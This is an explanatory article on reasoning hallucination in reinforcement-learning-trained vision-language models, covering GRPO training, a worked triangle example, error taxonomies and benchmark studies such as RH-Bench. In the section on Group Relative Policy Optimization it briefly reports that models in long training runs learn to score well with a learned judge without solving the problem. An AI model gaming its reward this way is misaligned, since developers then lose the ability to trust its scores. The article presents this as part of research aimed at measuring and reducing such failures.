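# Reasoning hallucination in vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning

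## How vision-language models are trained to reason

Reasoning hallucination in a vision-language model is a failure in which the model's written reasoning or final answer ignores, invents or contradicts what an image shows. A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Since early 2025, many developers have trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on mathematics and diagram problems. But some of those steps have little to do with the image. Explaining this requires knowing how an image gets into a language model and what the training rewards.

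### Images as tokens

Much of the open research starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba with 3, 7 or 72 billion parameters. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes each model as a combination of a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The merger joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares and maps them to a single vector of the length that the language model uses for words (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model). This vector is an image token, the visual counterpart of a text token, which is a word or part of one. An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 4,096 squares and so becomes 1,024 tokens. For the newer Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel squares, *VTCBench* (2025) reports 784 tokens for an image of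 the same size.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors then go into the context, the sequence of tokens the model works from, like those of any other token, so the language model has no separate channel for vision. The model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, an operation called attention computes a weight for every token already in the context, image and text alike, and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to one, and nothing in the mechanism reserves a share for the image. If the image tokens get almost no weight, the next word depends on the text and whatever earlier text tokens had already picked up from the image.

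The language model also brings a language prior, which is what it expects to be true from text alone, before it processes the image. In Qwen2.5-VL, the language model starts out as Qwen2.5, which was trained on text, and text is enough to learn that hands have five fingers and chessboards have 64 squares. The prior usually helps, but it does harm when the picture is unusual. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage meant to correct "strong but flawed knowledge priors" with tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces. When Qwen's developers prepared examples of long reasoning, they also discarded every visual mathematics problem that one of their models could solve from the text alone.

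### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each step joins the context, so later steps can build on it. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits this with making hard problems tractable by splitting them into smaller ones. It also notes that in a single linear chain, an error in one step carries forward into the rest.

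When a problem includes an image, the model often starts by describing the image in words. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the output into a perception part, which is this description, and a reasoning part, which the model generates from both the image and the description. The model can still attend to the image while reasoning, but it no longer has to, because the context now contains a text version. If that version misreads a label, the misread label looks like any other given of the problem. The description also tends to be short. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which perception took up 17.6% of the tokens in base models' outputs and 12–14% after reinforcement learning.

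The number of image tokens stays fixed as the model reasons, so the image's share of the context shrinks. With 1,024 image tokens and a 50-token question, the image makes up 95% of the context when the model writes its first word, 49% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 9% after 10,000. Its share of the model's attention need not shrink in the same way, since a model could in principle keep most of its attention on a few image tokens throughout. Some reasoning models also write shorter responses. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models whose answers to reasoning questions averaged between 262 and 473 tokens. At those lengths, an image of this size would still make up most of the context.

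Most of the models in the open studies get one image at the start and write text from then on. Qwen's developers, however, trained models to call a tool partway through their reasoning, read the result and continue from there, an approach they call "thinking with images".

### Two training routes

Developers usually build a reasoning model by further training an existing vision-language model, called the base model. Some apply reinforcement learning directly. Others start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to raise the probability of each successive token in worked examples, and then apply reinforcement learning. Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning alone. Of the nine models that Liu and colleagues tested, six were trained with reinforcement learning alone and three with both methods.

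Both routes follow a text-only precedent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers trained the first, R1-Zero, without worked examples. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, with no constraint on what the reasoning contained. During training, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, though the developers had not asked for this, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, the developers therefore started with several thousand worked examples in a readable style, then ran reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning.

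Training a vision-language model to reason by fine-tuning requires worked examples that discuss images. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, used other models to produce them. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption of each image. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images, received the caption and the question and wrote out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases such as references to "the caption", and an automatic verifier kept only the examples whose final answer was correct. This yielded 126,413 examples for fine-tuning. They read as if DeepSeek-R1 had looked at the images, though it had seen only captions. Because the verifier checked the final answer, an example could pass even if it contained a wrong statement about the image. Chen, Tu and colleagues left one geometry dataset out of the fine-tuning set because its captions repeatedly contained hallucinations.

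Chen and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning does more harm than good. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 31.8 on six mathematical reasoning benchmarks before fine-tuning, 21.6 after training on 25,000 examples, and 12.7 after training on all 126,413. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also lowered the final result by an average of 12.7%. They describe the imitated text as "pseudo reasoning paths" that are hesitant and long-winded like R1's reasoning but lack its substance.

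There is little basis for generalising from this, because the models were small, had already been through instruction training, and learned from examples made in one particular way. Qwen3-VL, a far larger effort, does begin with supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought. Its second stage uses text alone to transfer reasoning ability from a stronger teacher model, and the developers report that this also improved results on visual tasks. Reinforcement learning comes last. A good part of a vision-language model's reasoning ability may therefore come from training without images.

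### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the open studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the previous standard, needs a second model, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO removes that second model and compares answers to the same question with one another.

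For each question, the model samples a group of answers, with enough randomness that they differ. DeepSeek used 64 per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1. Vision-language studies often use fewer. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used five, and the vision-language experiments in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) used four.

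A checker then gives each answer a reward. The simplest and most common kind is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct and, often, whether it is in the required format. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek preferred fixed rules to a learned judge, because models in long training runs find ways to score well with a learned judge without solving the problem. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one is hard to exploit in this way, but it doesn't take the image into account. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) identify this as the flaw in the method in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, and some newer methods add a reward that checks perception.

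Next, GRPO turns the rewards into advantages. For answer *i* in a group of *G*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of the answer and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. An answer's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group average and negative if it is below. Under an outcome reward, every token in the answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sentence about the diagram, a line of algebra or the final number. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

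The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. For each token, GRPO divides its probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved outside a set range around 1 in the direction that increases the training objective. This prevents one small group of answers from changing the model too much.

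Finally, the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference. In principle this keeps the model's behavior, including how it uses the image, close to what it was before training, but the strength of the penalty varies widely. The coefficient was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, 0.01 in the study by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, and 0.001 for R1, whose developers also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* used no penalty in its vision-language runs.

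### A worked example

Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with two angles labelled 50° and 60°, and the question asks for the third. The correct answer is 70°. The model samples five answers:

| Answer | What the reasoning takes from the diagram | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angles of 50° and 60° (correct) | 70° | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Two equal sides with a 40° angle between them (wrong) | 70° | 1 | +1.22 |
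| 3 | Angles of 50° and 60° (correct), then a slip in the subtraction | 80° | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Angles of 50° and 80° (wrong) | 50° | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | A right angle and an angle of 50° (wrong) | 40° | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the population standard deviation is 0.49, so a right answer gets an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 = +1.22 and a wrong one gets −0.4 / 0.49 = −0.82. Answer 2 describes a triangle that is not in the picture, but its arithmetic gives the correct answer, 70, by coincidence. GRPO therefore reinforces that misreading as strongly as the correct reading in answer 1. Answer 3 reads the diagram correctly but subtracts wrong, so training makes both the correct reading and the bad subtraction less likely.

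The exact advantages depend on which formula is used for the group standard deviation, a general point made in *OR Else* (2026). With the sample formula instead of the population one, they become +1.10 and −0.73, and the two right answers still receive the same advantage. The question's difficulty has a larger effect. If only answer 2 had been right, its advantage under the population formula would have been +2.0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias of the formula, which gives extra weight to questions where the answers hardly vary in correctness. A right answer reached by misreading a hard diagram can therefore receive a larger advantage than one reached by reading an easy diagram correctly.

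The example shows how this training could reward the failure, but not whether the failure occurs or how often. Most misreadings probably end like answers 4 and 5, with a wrong result and a negative advantage. In those cases, an outcome reward does teach a model to read diagrams properly. How much the training rewards the failure depends on how often a misreading still leads to the right answer. This need not be rare on multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right one time in four.

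Wu and colleagues found that the outcome reward tracks sound reasoning more closely than correct reading of the image. They used Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles drawn by a program, so that they knew exactly what each image contained, and sampled 2,500 answers in each setting. The outcome reward had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with sound reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 with a correct transcription of the image. They attribute the difference to noisy credit for perception, since a correct reading earns a reward only if the reasoning after it also succeeds. The models had only about 2 billion parameters and the puzzles were artificial, so the correlations could differ on photographs or charts.

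## What counts as reasoning hallucination, and how it differs from factual hallucination

In the triangle example, answers 2, 4 and 5 come from misreading the diagram, while answer 3 comes from reading it correctly and then getting the subtraction wrong. Only the misreadings are reasoning hallucinations. The term excludes slips of arithmetic or logic, as well as factual hallucinations, which are false claims about the world that a model makes from memory and could not have checked against the input. The difference matters because a model that misremembers dates probably needs different training from one that miscounts people in photographs.

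### Four forms

The simplest form is a perception error that the model carries through its reasoning. Liu and colleagues call this misrecognition and describe a reasoning model that counted three people in a picture of four and answered accordingly. Every step after the miscount can be logical. The error can also concern a relation between objects that the model has identified correctly. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a picture of a dragon stabbing a knight. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, noted that both held swords, but it described the dragon's sword as pointing away from the knight and concluded that the knight was stabbing the dragon.

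A model can also start from a correct observation that a language prior then overrides. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning bias. Ling and colleagues give the example of an image meant to show a little boy guiding a parent. InternVL-3.5-8B, an open model that reasons before it answers, wrote that the boy was "slightly ahead" of the woman holding his hand. Its next sentence began with "Typically" and described how parents lead children, and it then concluded that the parent was guiding the boy. The example is imperfect because who is guiding whom in a still picture is partly a matter of interpretation, unlike a count of people.

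Invented evidence is a visual detail that the reasoning cites but the image does not contain. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) gives the example of a chain of thought that mentions a dog in a picture without animals. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang et al., 2026) points out that such objects or relations may first appear in the chain of thought and then spread to the answer through later steps. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) found that most answers after a hallucinated chain also contained hallucinated content, but some did not. Unlike a misread label, invented evidence in principle corresponds to nothing in the picture. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the model may have mistaken a shadow for a dog and its text may not show this.

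Finally, the answer can contradict the model's own reasoning. In another of Ling and colleagues' pictures, a man rides a bicycle while a girl walks beside him, holding a rope attached to the handlebars. Option A had the father guiding a girl on a bike, and option B had the girl guiding her father. InternVL-3.5-8B ruled out A because the girl was not on the bike, concluded that the answer must be B, and then gave A as its final answer. Ling and colleagues attribute this to a language prior that returned at the last step, but that is a guess, since a slip in writing the letter would look the same. In either case, the model had read the image correctly, so an answer that contradicted its reasoning also contradicted the image. If a model misreads the image but still answers correctly, the hallucination is in the reasoning chain and not in the answer.

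These cases illustrate the forms but are not evidence that reinforcement learning causes them. Ling and colleagues compared models that reason before answering with models that don't, and did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### How factual hallucination differs

Identifying a factual hallucination requires facts from outside the input. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, a reader needs another source to find the error, whereas a count of the people in a photograph can be checked against the photograph. Research on text-only models makes a similar distinction. The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or with itself, judged without outside facts. All four forms of reasoning hallucination fit that description, with an image as the input.

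A person can therefore check a claim about the image by looking at the image, but has to check a claim about the world against an outside source. *HalluScope* (2026) uses this as a criterion for its "perception-level" errors, which a person can verify directly from the image. A chain of thought usually mixes both kinds of claim with inferences. Uppaal and colleagues split each chain into perception steps, which refer to the image, and reasoning steps, which build on earlier steps. In their scheme, only a perception step can be faithful or unfaithful to the image. Checking a claim against an image can still take expertise, as with medical scans, which radiologists train for years to read.

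The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. A model should look at the image again if it is unsure of a visual detail, but rereading the prompt can't supply a forgotten date, so a model that is unsure of a fact should search for it or say that it does not know. Uppaal and colleagues built a correction method on the idea of looking again. A detector flags the first perception step that does not match the image, and the model rewrites that step under an instruction to ground it in the image. If the new version also fails, the model tries again, up to a set limit, and then continues reasoning from the corrected step.

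Looking again also has limits, since a picture may be blurred, cropped or missing. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, accepts "uncertain" as an answer when a question comes without its image, but marks it wrong when the image is there.

*Cognitive Mirage* (2023), an early survey, traced hallucination in language models mainly to false knowledge in the training data. It traced hallucination in multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to the difficulty of turning an encoded image into language. Neither explanation involves reinforcement learning, where an outcome reward is another source of error because it can reinforce a misreading, as with answer 2 in the triangle example.

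This last contrast is the weakest of the four because training encourages both errors partly in the same way. Under a plain outcome reward, a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" normally earns none, whether the model is guessing at a date or a blurred label. These arguments are also based on the design of the reward, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly it affects a model.

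### The image-swap test

A claim is about a visual fact if replacing the image with another that the question still fits could change the true answer. Otherwise, the claim is about the world, logic or arithmetic.

The test works best on single claims within a chain of thought. For example, whether "The labelled angles are 50° and 60°" is true depends on the diagram, so a model that gets the labels wrong has hallucinated about the image. "The angles of a triangle add up to 180°" is true whatever the diagram shows, so a model that puts the sum at 200° has made a factual error about geometry.

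The test concerns only what is true. To see what a model does, researchers can actually swap the image and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Guan and colleagues collected 165 images and edited them by hand to make another 181, for example by flipping them, masking parts or changing characters and colours. They wrote 1,129 questions, most of them about one of these images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, answered 38% of the questions about edited images correctly, about the same as the random baseline of 39%. It answered 80% of the other questions correctly. The results date from before developers trained vision-language models to reason at length, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do.

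One of the edits swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. Without any map, GPT-4V correctly named Delaware as the farthest north of the states in the question. It gave the same answer with the edited map, and Guan and colleagues counted this as a hallucination. That is fair if the question is about the map, but if it is about the actual United States, Delaware is still correct and the model is right to rely on memory. The swap test gives a clear result only when the question is clearly about one or the other.

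### Hard cases

A right answer supported by invented evidence counts as reasoning hallucination, because the definition covers the chain as well as the answer. Uppaal and colleagues show examples from ThinkLite-VL, one of the models that Liu and colleagues list as trained by reinforcement learning alone. The problem also occurs in other models. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports visual perception errors in 29% of the responses in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the correct final answer. It is hard to tell what the false detail contributed to the answer because, as Uppaal and colleagues note, a model may get its answer from internal representations of the image and write the chain afterwards as a justification. The invented detail would then mislead the reader without having caused the answer.

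Answer 3 in the triangle example contains a correct reading of the diagram followed by an arithmetic mistake, so it is a reasoning error and not a reasoning hallucination. The false step is "180 − 110 = 80", which is false with any diagram. The final answer, 80° instead of 70°, also contradicts the image, but only in a loose sense.

Other papers do list calculation errors as a type of hallucination, including *FG-PRM* (2024), on text-only mathematics, and *HalluScope*, on models that take images. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures from process failures more formally. Let *e*(*I*) be the evidence that a model extracts from image *I*, and let *P* be the correct procedure for getting from that evidence to the answer. A perceptual failure occurs when *e*(*I*) lacks the detail on which the decision depends. A process failure occurs when *e*(*I*) includes this detail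 but the final answer differs from the result of applying *P* to *e*(*I*).

By that definition, the bad subtraction and the case of the boy and his parent are both process failures. They are still worth separating, because the model that subtracts wrongly keeps both angles to the end, whereas the model in the other case replaces what it took from the image with an expectation.

Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers that the dog has four. Under the swap test, this is a visual error, even though the answer fits common knowledge about dogs, because the correct answer would change to four if the picture showed an ordinary dog. A model that answers "five" and adds that the picture looks edited has made no mistake.

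Ling and colleagues built a benchmark for conflicts of this kind from 400 generated images in which the participants swap their usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. Models had to choose between the ordinary description and the unusual one, which was always correct. Five human annotators averaged 94.8%. Open models that answered directly scored between 32.8% and 47.5%. Ling and colleagues describe this as chance level, but it is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a bias towards the ordinary description. Open models that reasoned first scored between 54.5% and 68.3%.

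So reasoning helped on these images overall, even though it also produced the mistakes about the boy and the bicycle. The improvement may not have come from training for reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct normally answers directly, but its score rose from 38.0% to 64.3% when Ling and colleagues prompted it to write out its reasoning. The version of the same size that Qwen trained to reason scored 64.0%.

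A further test gives some idea of whether the models misread these pictures or overrode what they had read. Each model described the image in words, and three stronger models then chose between the two options from the description alone. Using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's descriptions, they chose correctly 76.2% of the time on average, twice that model's accuracy when it answered directly. Its descriptions must often have included the unusual relation that its answers missed, so poor perception can't fully explain the errors, at least for this model.

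To answer "Where does this bird spend the winter?", a model must recognise the bird in the picture and know where that species winters. Mistaking a European barn swallow for a sparrow is a visual error, while identifying the swallow correctly but stating that swallows winter in Norway is a factual error. The swap test has to be applied to each claim separately, because a different bird would change the answer to the whole question.

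Even the naming step requires both perception and knowledge. A model may correctly identify the forked tail and red throat but not know which species has them. A reader can tell which one failed when the chain lists these features, but not when it only names a species. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) addresses the problem of attributing such errors.

A model can answer some questions from the text alone. Guan and colleagues call these "visual supplement" questions, and they make up 538 of the 1,129 questions in *HallusionBench*. One example is whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. A model that answers from memory has not hallucinated, even if it ignores the map beside the question, because ignoring the image is a fault only when the answer depends on it. Nor is it a fault to ignore the image in a geometry problem whose wording already states both angles.

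But if the model writes that the map shows Texas to be larger when there is no map, it has invented evidence, even though its answer is right. *MIRAGE* (2026) calls such an answer a "mirage", and it can be correct and coherent throughout.

### Where the term came from and how authors use it

Hallucination in vision-language models at first mostly meant mentioning objects that were not in the picture, typically in a caption. Tests also focused on objects. *MME-Survey* (2024) describes one of the best known, POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the image. Uppaal and colleagues object that this focus overlooks errors in counts, colours and spatial relations, which make up a large share of visual errors.

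*HallusionBench* divided the errors by cause into visual illusion, where the model misinterpreted the image, and language hallucination, where it relied on assumptions from memory without relevant visual input. Guan and colleagues inferred the cause by comparing a model's answers about an original image and an edited version. If the model was right about the original and gave the same answer, now wrong, about the edited version, they attributed the failure to language hallucination. If it gave a different wrong answer about the edited version or was unsure, they attributed the failure to visual illusion. By human evaluation, 46% of GPT-4V's failures were visual illusions, 22% were language hallucinations, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

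*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a shift from surface mismatches towards conflicts between what a model has learned and what its input shows. In *HallusionBench*, visual illusion roughly matches the perception errors above, and language hallucination includes cases where a prior overrides the image. The benchmark has no separate category for invented evidence or self-contradiction. Both appear in written reasoning, while its questions require only a yes or a no.

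Later work uses "reasoning hallucination" in a narrower sense that nearly reverses the one used here. In *MIRAGE*, a benchmark unrelated to the 2026 work of the same name, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for errors that occur after a model has perceived the image correctly. They started with about 18,000 questions and had three open models describe the images. They kept the questions for which the descriptions were consistently accurate but the reasoning often failed, then balanced the topics, which left 1,329. By their definition, the bad subtraction is a reasoning hallucination, but the miscount of four people as three is not. Their benchmark therefore measures a different failure from the perception scores of Liu and colleagues, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

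*HalluClear* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, also separates perception from reasoning. It counts an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning as a reasoning hallucination. Two other papers make similar distinctions based on what happens inside the model. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) attributes errors either to the layers that handle perception or to those that handle reasoning. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) separates a model that ignores the relevant region of the image and guesses from one that attends to that region but then gives a conflicting explanation.

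| Work | Failure to take in the image | Failure after taking it in |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Perception-induced hallucination | Reasoning-induced hallucination |
| *HalluScope* | Perception-level hallucination | Reasoning-level hallucination |
| *HalluClear* | Perception hallucination | Reasoning hallucination |
| *Seeing is not Enough* | Perceptual failure | Process failure |
| *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* | Perceptual bias | Reasoning drift |
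| *SPD-Faith Bench* | Perceptual blindness | Perception-reasoning dissociation |

The terms in each column overlap but are not equivalent. *HalluScope* classifies errors about spatial relations as reasoning errors because they require comparing several objects. The knight and dragon example would probably fall under reasoning too, although Ling and colleagues treat it as a failure to connect vision with language. The two categories also don't cover every hallucination. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* reports a manual check of 200 hallucinations that attributed about 16% to perceptual bias, 20% to reasoning drift and 10% to a combination of the two, leaving more than half unassigned.

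Some definitions do not separate visual from factual errors. Fang and colleagues describe hallucination as plausible content that is "factually incorrect or visually irrelevant", which would include a wrong date for a battle. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) associates factual hallucination with language models and errors about image details with multimodal models. Kong and colleagues come closest to the definition used here, describing hallucination as plausible content that is inconsistent with the visual input and that can arise in the chain of thought as well as in the answer.

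## Comparisons of reasoning models with the models they were trained from

Researchers can test whether reasoning training makes a vision-language model worse at reading images by asking the reasoning model and its base model the same questions. The two share an architecture and starting weights, so a consistent difference between them must come from what the developers did afterwards. The cause could be the change in weights, the several hundred tokens the reasoning model writes before it answers, which the base model normally doesn't, or both. Comparing final scores can't separate these causes.

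Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were trained from. Two of the reasoning models have 3 billion parameters (Curr-ReFT and LLM-R1) and six have 7 billion (Vision-R1, ThinkLite-VL, R1-OneVision, MM-R1, MM-Eureka and OpenVLThinker). The questions came from five existing benchmarks that Liu and colleagues treat as tests of perception. MMVP, MMEval-Pro and VMCBench are multiple-choice, while Bingo and MMHal-Bench are open-ended.

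### Scores on perception benchmarks

All eight reasoning models did worse overall than their base models, by widely varying amounts. On the hardest of the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 36.0%, and the two reasoning models built on it scored 28.7% and 24.0%. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 47.3%, and its six reasoning models scored between 43.0% and 47.0%.

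Liu and colleagues attribute the deficit to reasoning itself and not to model size, because it appeared at both sizes. Size may also matter, since the small models lost 7 and 12 points on that benchmark, while the larger ones lost between 0.3 and 4.3. But with only two small models, the gap could equally reflect how their developers trained them.

The smallest losses are also hard to tell from noise, since 0.3 points on a 300-question test is a single question. All six of the larger models scored below the base model, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because all six comparisons use the same base score. A few lucky answers from the base model would make every reasoning model look worse.

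It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. Liu and colleagues interpret a higher score as less hallucination, but a model can also lose points through a logical error or by putting its answer in the wrong format. Elsewhere in the paper, they list the same five benchmarks as tests of general reasoning about natural images. A benchmark that grades only the answer also fails to detect invented evidence in a reasoning chain that ends correctly.

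Two examples show this kind of hallucination. In one, the models were asked whether there was a sports ball in a picture of a batter, a catcher and an umpire. The base model answered that no ball was visible. R1-OneVision reasoned that baseball games inherently involve a ball and answered yes. In the other, a reasoning model noted that a picture of an orange-juice stall did not directly show any cups, then decided that a juice stall would probably have some and answered that there was a cup. Both models wrote out the step from expectation to answer, so the chain of thought at least gave the language prior a way to influence the answer that it would not have had if the model had answered directly.

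### Reinforcement learning alone or after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also grouped the reasoning models by training method. On four perception benchmarks, the base models scored highest, followed by the models trained with reinforcement learning alone. The models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning scored lowest.

Both groups went through reinforcement learning, so if an outcome reward were the main reason that models stop reading images properly, their losses should be about equal. The larger loss in the second group suggests that imitating worked examples does damage of its own. That would fit Chen, Tu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning lowered the final result, though they measured mathematical reasoning and not perception.

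Liu and colleagues did not retrain any models, which they list as a limitation of the study. They relied on technical reports and other public documents for details of each model's training. Separate teams developed the models, which differ in their training data, the number of examples and their developers' choices, and any of these differences could produce the ordering. R1-OneVision, for example, belongs to the group with fine-tuning but also had one of the larger datasets, with about 150,000 samples. MM-R1 had about 6,000, all mathematical.

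Their explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a fixed style of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning lets it develop shorter, more flexible chains of reasoning. In one example, OpenVLThinker reasoned at length about a picture of a shoe and wrongly concluded that the laces were already tied. Ocean-R1, trained with reinforcement learning alone, wrote less and answered correctly. One pair of answers can't establish the explanation, but if it is right, the same model should read images better when it reasons for less time.

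### Changing how long a model reasons

Liu and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models and six benchmarks, some for reasoning and some for perception. They varied the reasoning length in three ways.

The simplest method was a token budget, a hard limit on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. The second method lengthened the reasoning by letting the model reason under a limit of 4,096 tokens and, after it stopped, appending the word "Wait" to prompt it to continue.

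The third method, latent state steering, acts on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Liu and colleagues collected responses to the test questions and sorted them into long and short ones. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the hidden states over the reasoning tokens in each group and took the difference:

*d*^ℓ = *S*^ℓ_long − *S*^ℓ_short

This gives a direction that separates long reasoning from short. While the model answered, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every layer:

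*S*^ℓ_steered = *S*^ℓ + α*d*^ℓ

They varied α between −0.15 and 0.15. Positive values made the model reason for longer and negative values made it stop sooner.

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning from 0 to 600 tokens on reasoning benchmarks and from 0 to 300 on perception benchmarks. On both kinds of task, accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, but the best length depended on the task. Longer chains helped on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures, while scores on MMHal-Bench peaked at short or moderate lengths. Even the longest of these chains are short for current reasoning models, so the experiment has little bearing on chains of 10,000 tokens.

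Steering may affect accuracy in ways unrelated to length. The model is unmodified at α = 0, and the shortest and longest chains come from the largest changes to its hidden states. If any large change makes the model less accurate, accuracy would peak in the middle even if length had no effect. The steering direction could also reflect question difficulty as well as length, because the questions that drew long responses were probably harder on average. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the other two methods don't edit the hidden states and Liu and colleagues report the same trend across methods.

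Another condition, called Zerothink, keeps the format of a chain of thought but leaves out its content. Scores on both perception and reasoning tasks fell below those at normal reasoning lengths. If the written reasoning were what harmed perception, removing it should have raised the perception scores. Training may have made the models depend on having a chain, or the models may never have been trained on empty chains. In either case, the length of the chain can't be the only cause of the loss in perception relative to the base model.

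### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

Reasoning and perception peak at different reasoning-chain lengths, so testing a model at only one length can mislead. The same model may look good at perception and poor at mathematics with short chains, and the reverse with long ones. Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, RH-Bench, and a metric, RH-AUC, that covers a range of lengths.

RH-Bench has 1,000 items, 500 for reasoning and 500 for perception, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions in each half. For each reasoning length *T*, the model gets a reasoning score *R*_T and a perception score *H*_T, where a higher *H*_T means less hallucination. The researchers rescale both sets of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, sort the pairs by reasoning score, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

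RH-AUC = Σ ½ (*R*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − *R*₍ᵢ₎)(*H*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ + *H*₍ᵢ₎)

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs in the sorted list. Each term is the area of a trapezoid, which equals the gain in reasoning score times the average of the two perception scores.

Suppose a model's normalized reasoning scores at three lengths are 0, 0.6 and 1, and its perception scores at the same lengths are 1, 0.8 and 0. The area of the first trapezoid is 0.6 × (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.54, and that of the second is 0.4 × (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.16. The RH-AUC is their sum, 0.70. The metric is meant to give higher scores to models like this one, which get most of their improvement in reasoning before their perception drops much.

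Normalization removes a good deal of information, however. If each model's scores are scaled to that model's own range, as the formula implies, neither the level of its perception nor the size of the drop affects the result. Four invented models show what this does:

| Model | Reasoning accuracy at three lengths | Perception accuracy at the same lengths | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 46%, 50% | 60%, 58%, 50% | 0.70 |
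| B | 40%, 46%, 50% | 60.0%, 59.8%, 59.0% | 0.70 |
| C | 40%, 45%, 50% | 60%, 55%, 50% | 0.50 |
| D | 40%, 45%, 50% | 50%, 55%, 60% | 0.50 |

Models A and B have the same RH-AUC, although A loses ten points of perception accuracy as its reasoning improves and B loses one point, or five questions out of 500. The sampling error of an accuracy measured on 500 questions is about two points, so B's whole curve could be noise. Models C and D differ even more, yet both have an RH-AUC of 0.50. Perception falls steadily in C as reasoning improves, while in D the two improve together.

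The nine reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested on RH-Bench had RH-AUC scores between 0.46 and 0.63, not far from that ambiguous midpoint. LLM-R1 (3 billion parameters) and R1-OneVision (7 billion) both scored 0.46, but their perception accuracies were 48.7% and 55.7%, a difference of 35 questions out of 500. A user who needed accurate readings of images would clearly prefer R1-OneVision, so RH-AUC is best read alongside the raw accuracies.

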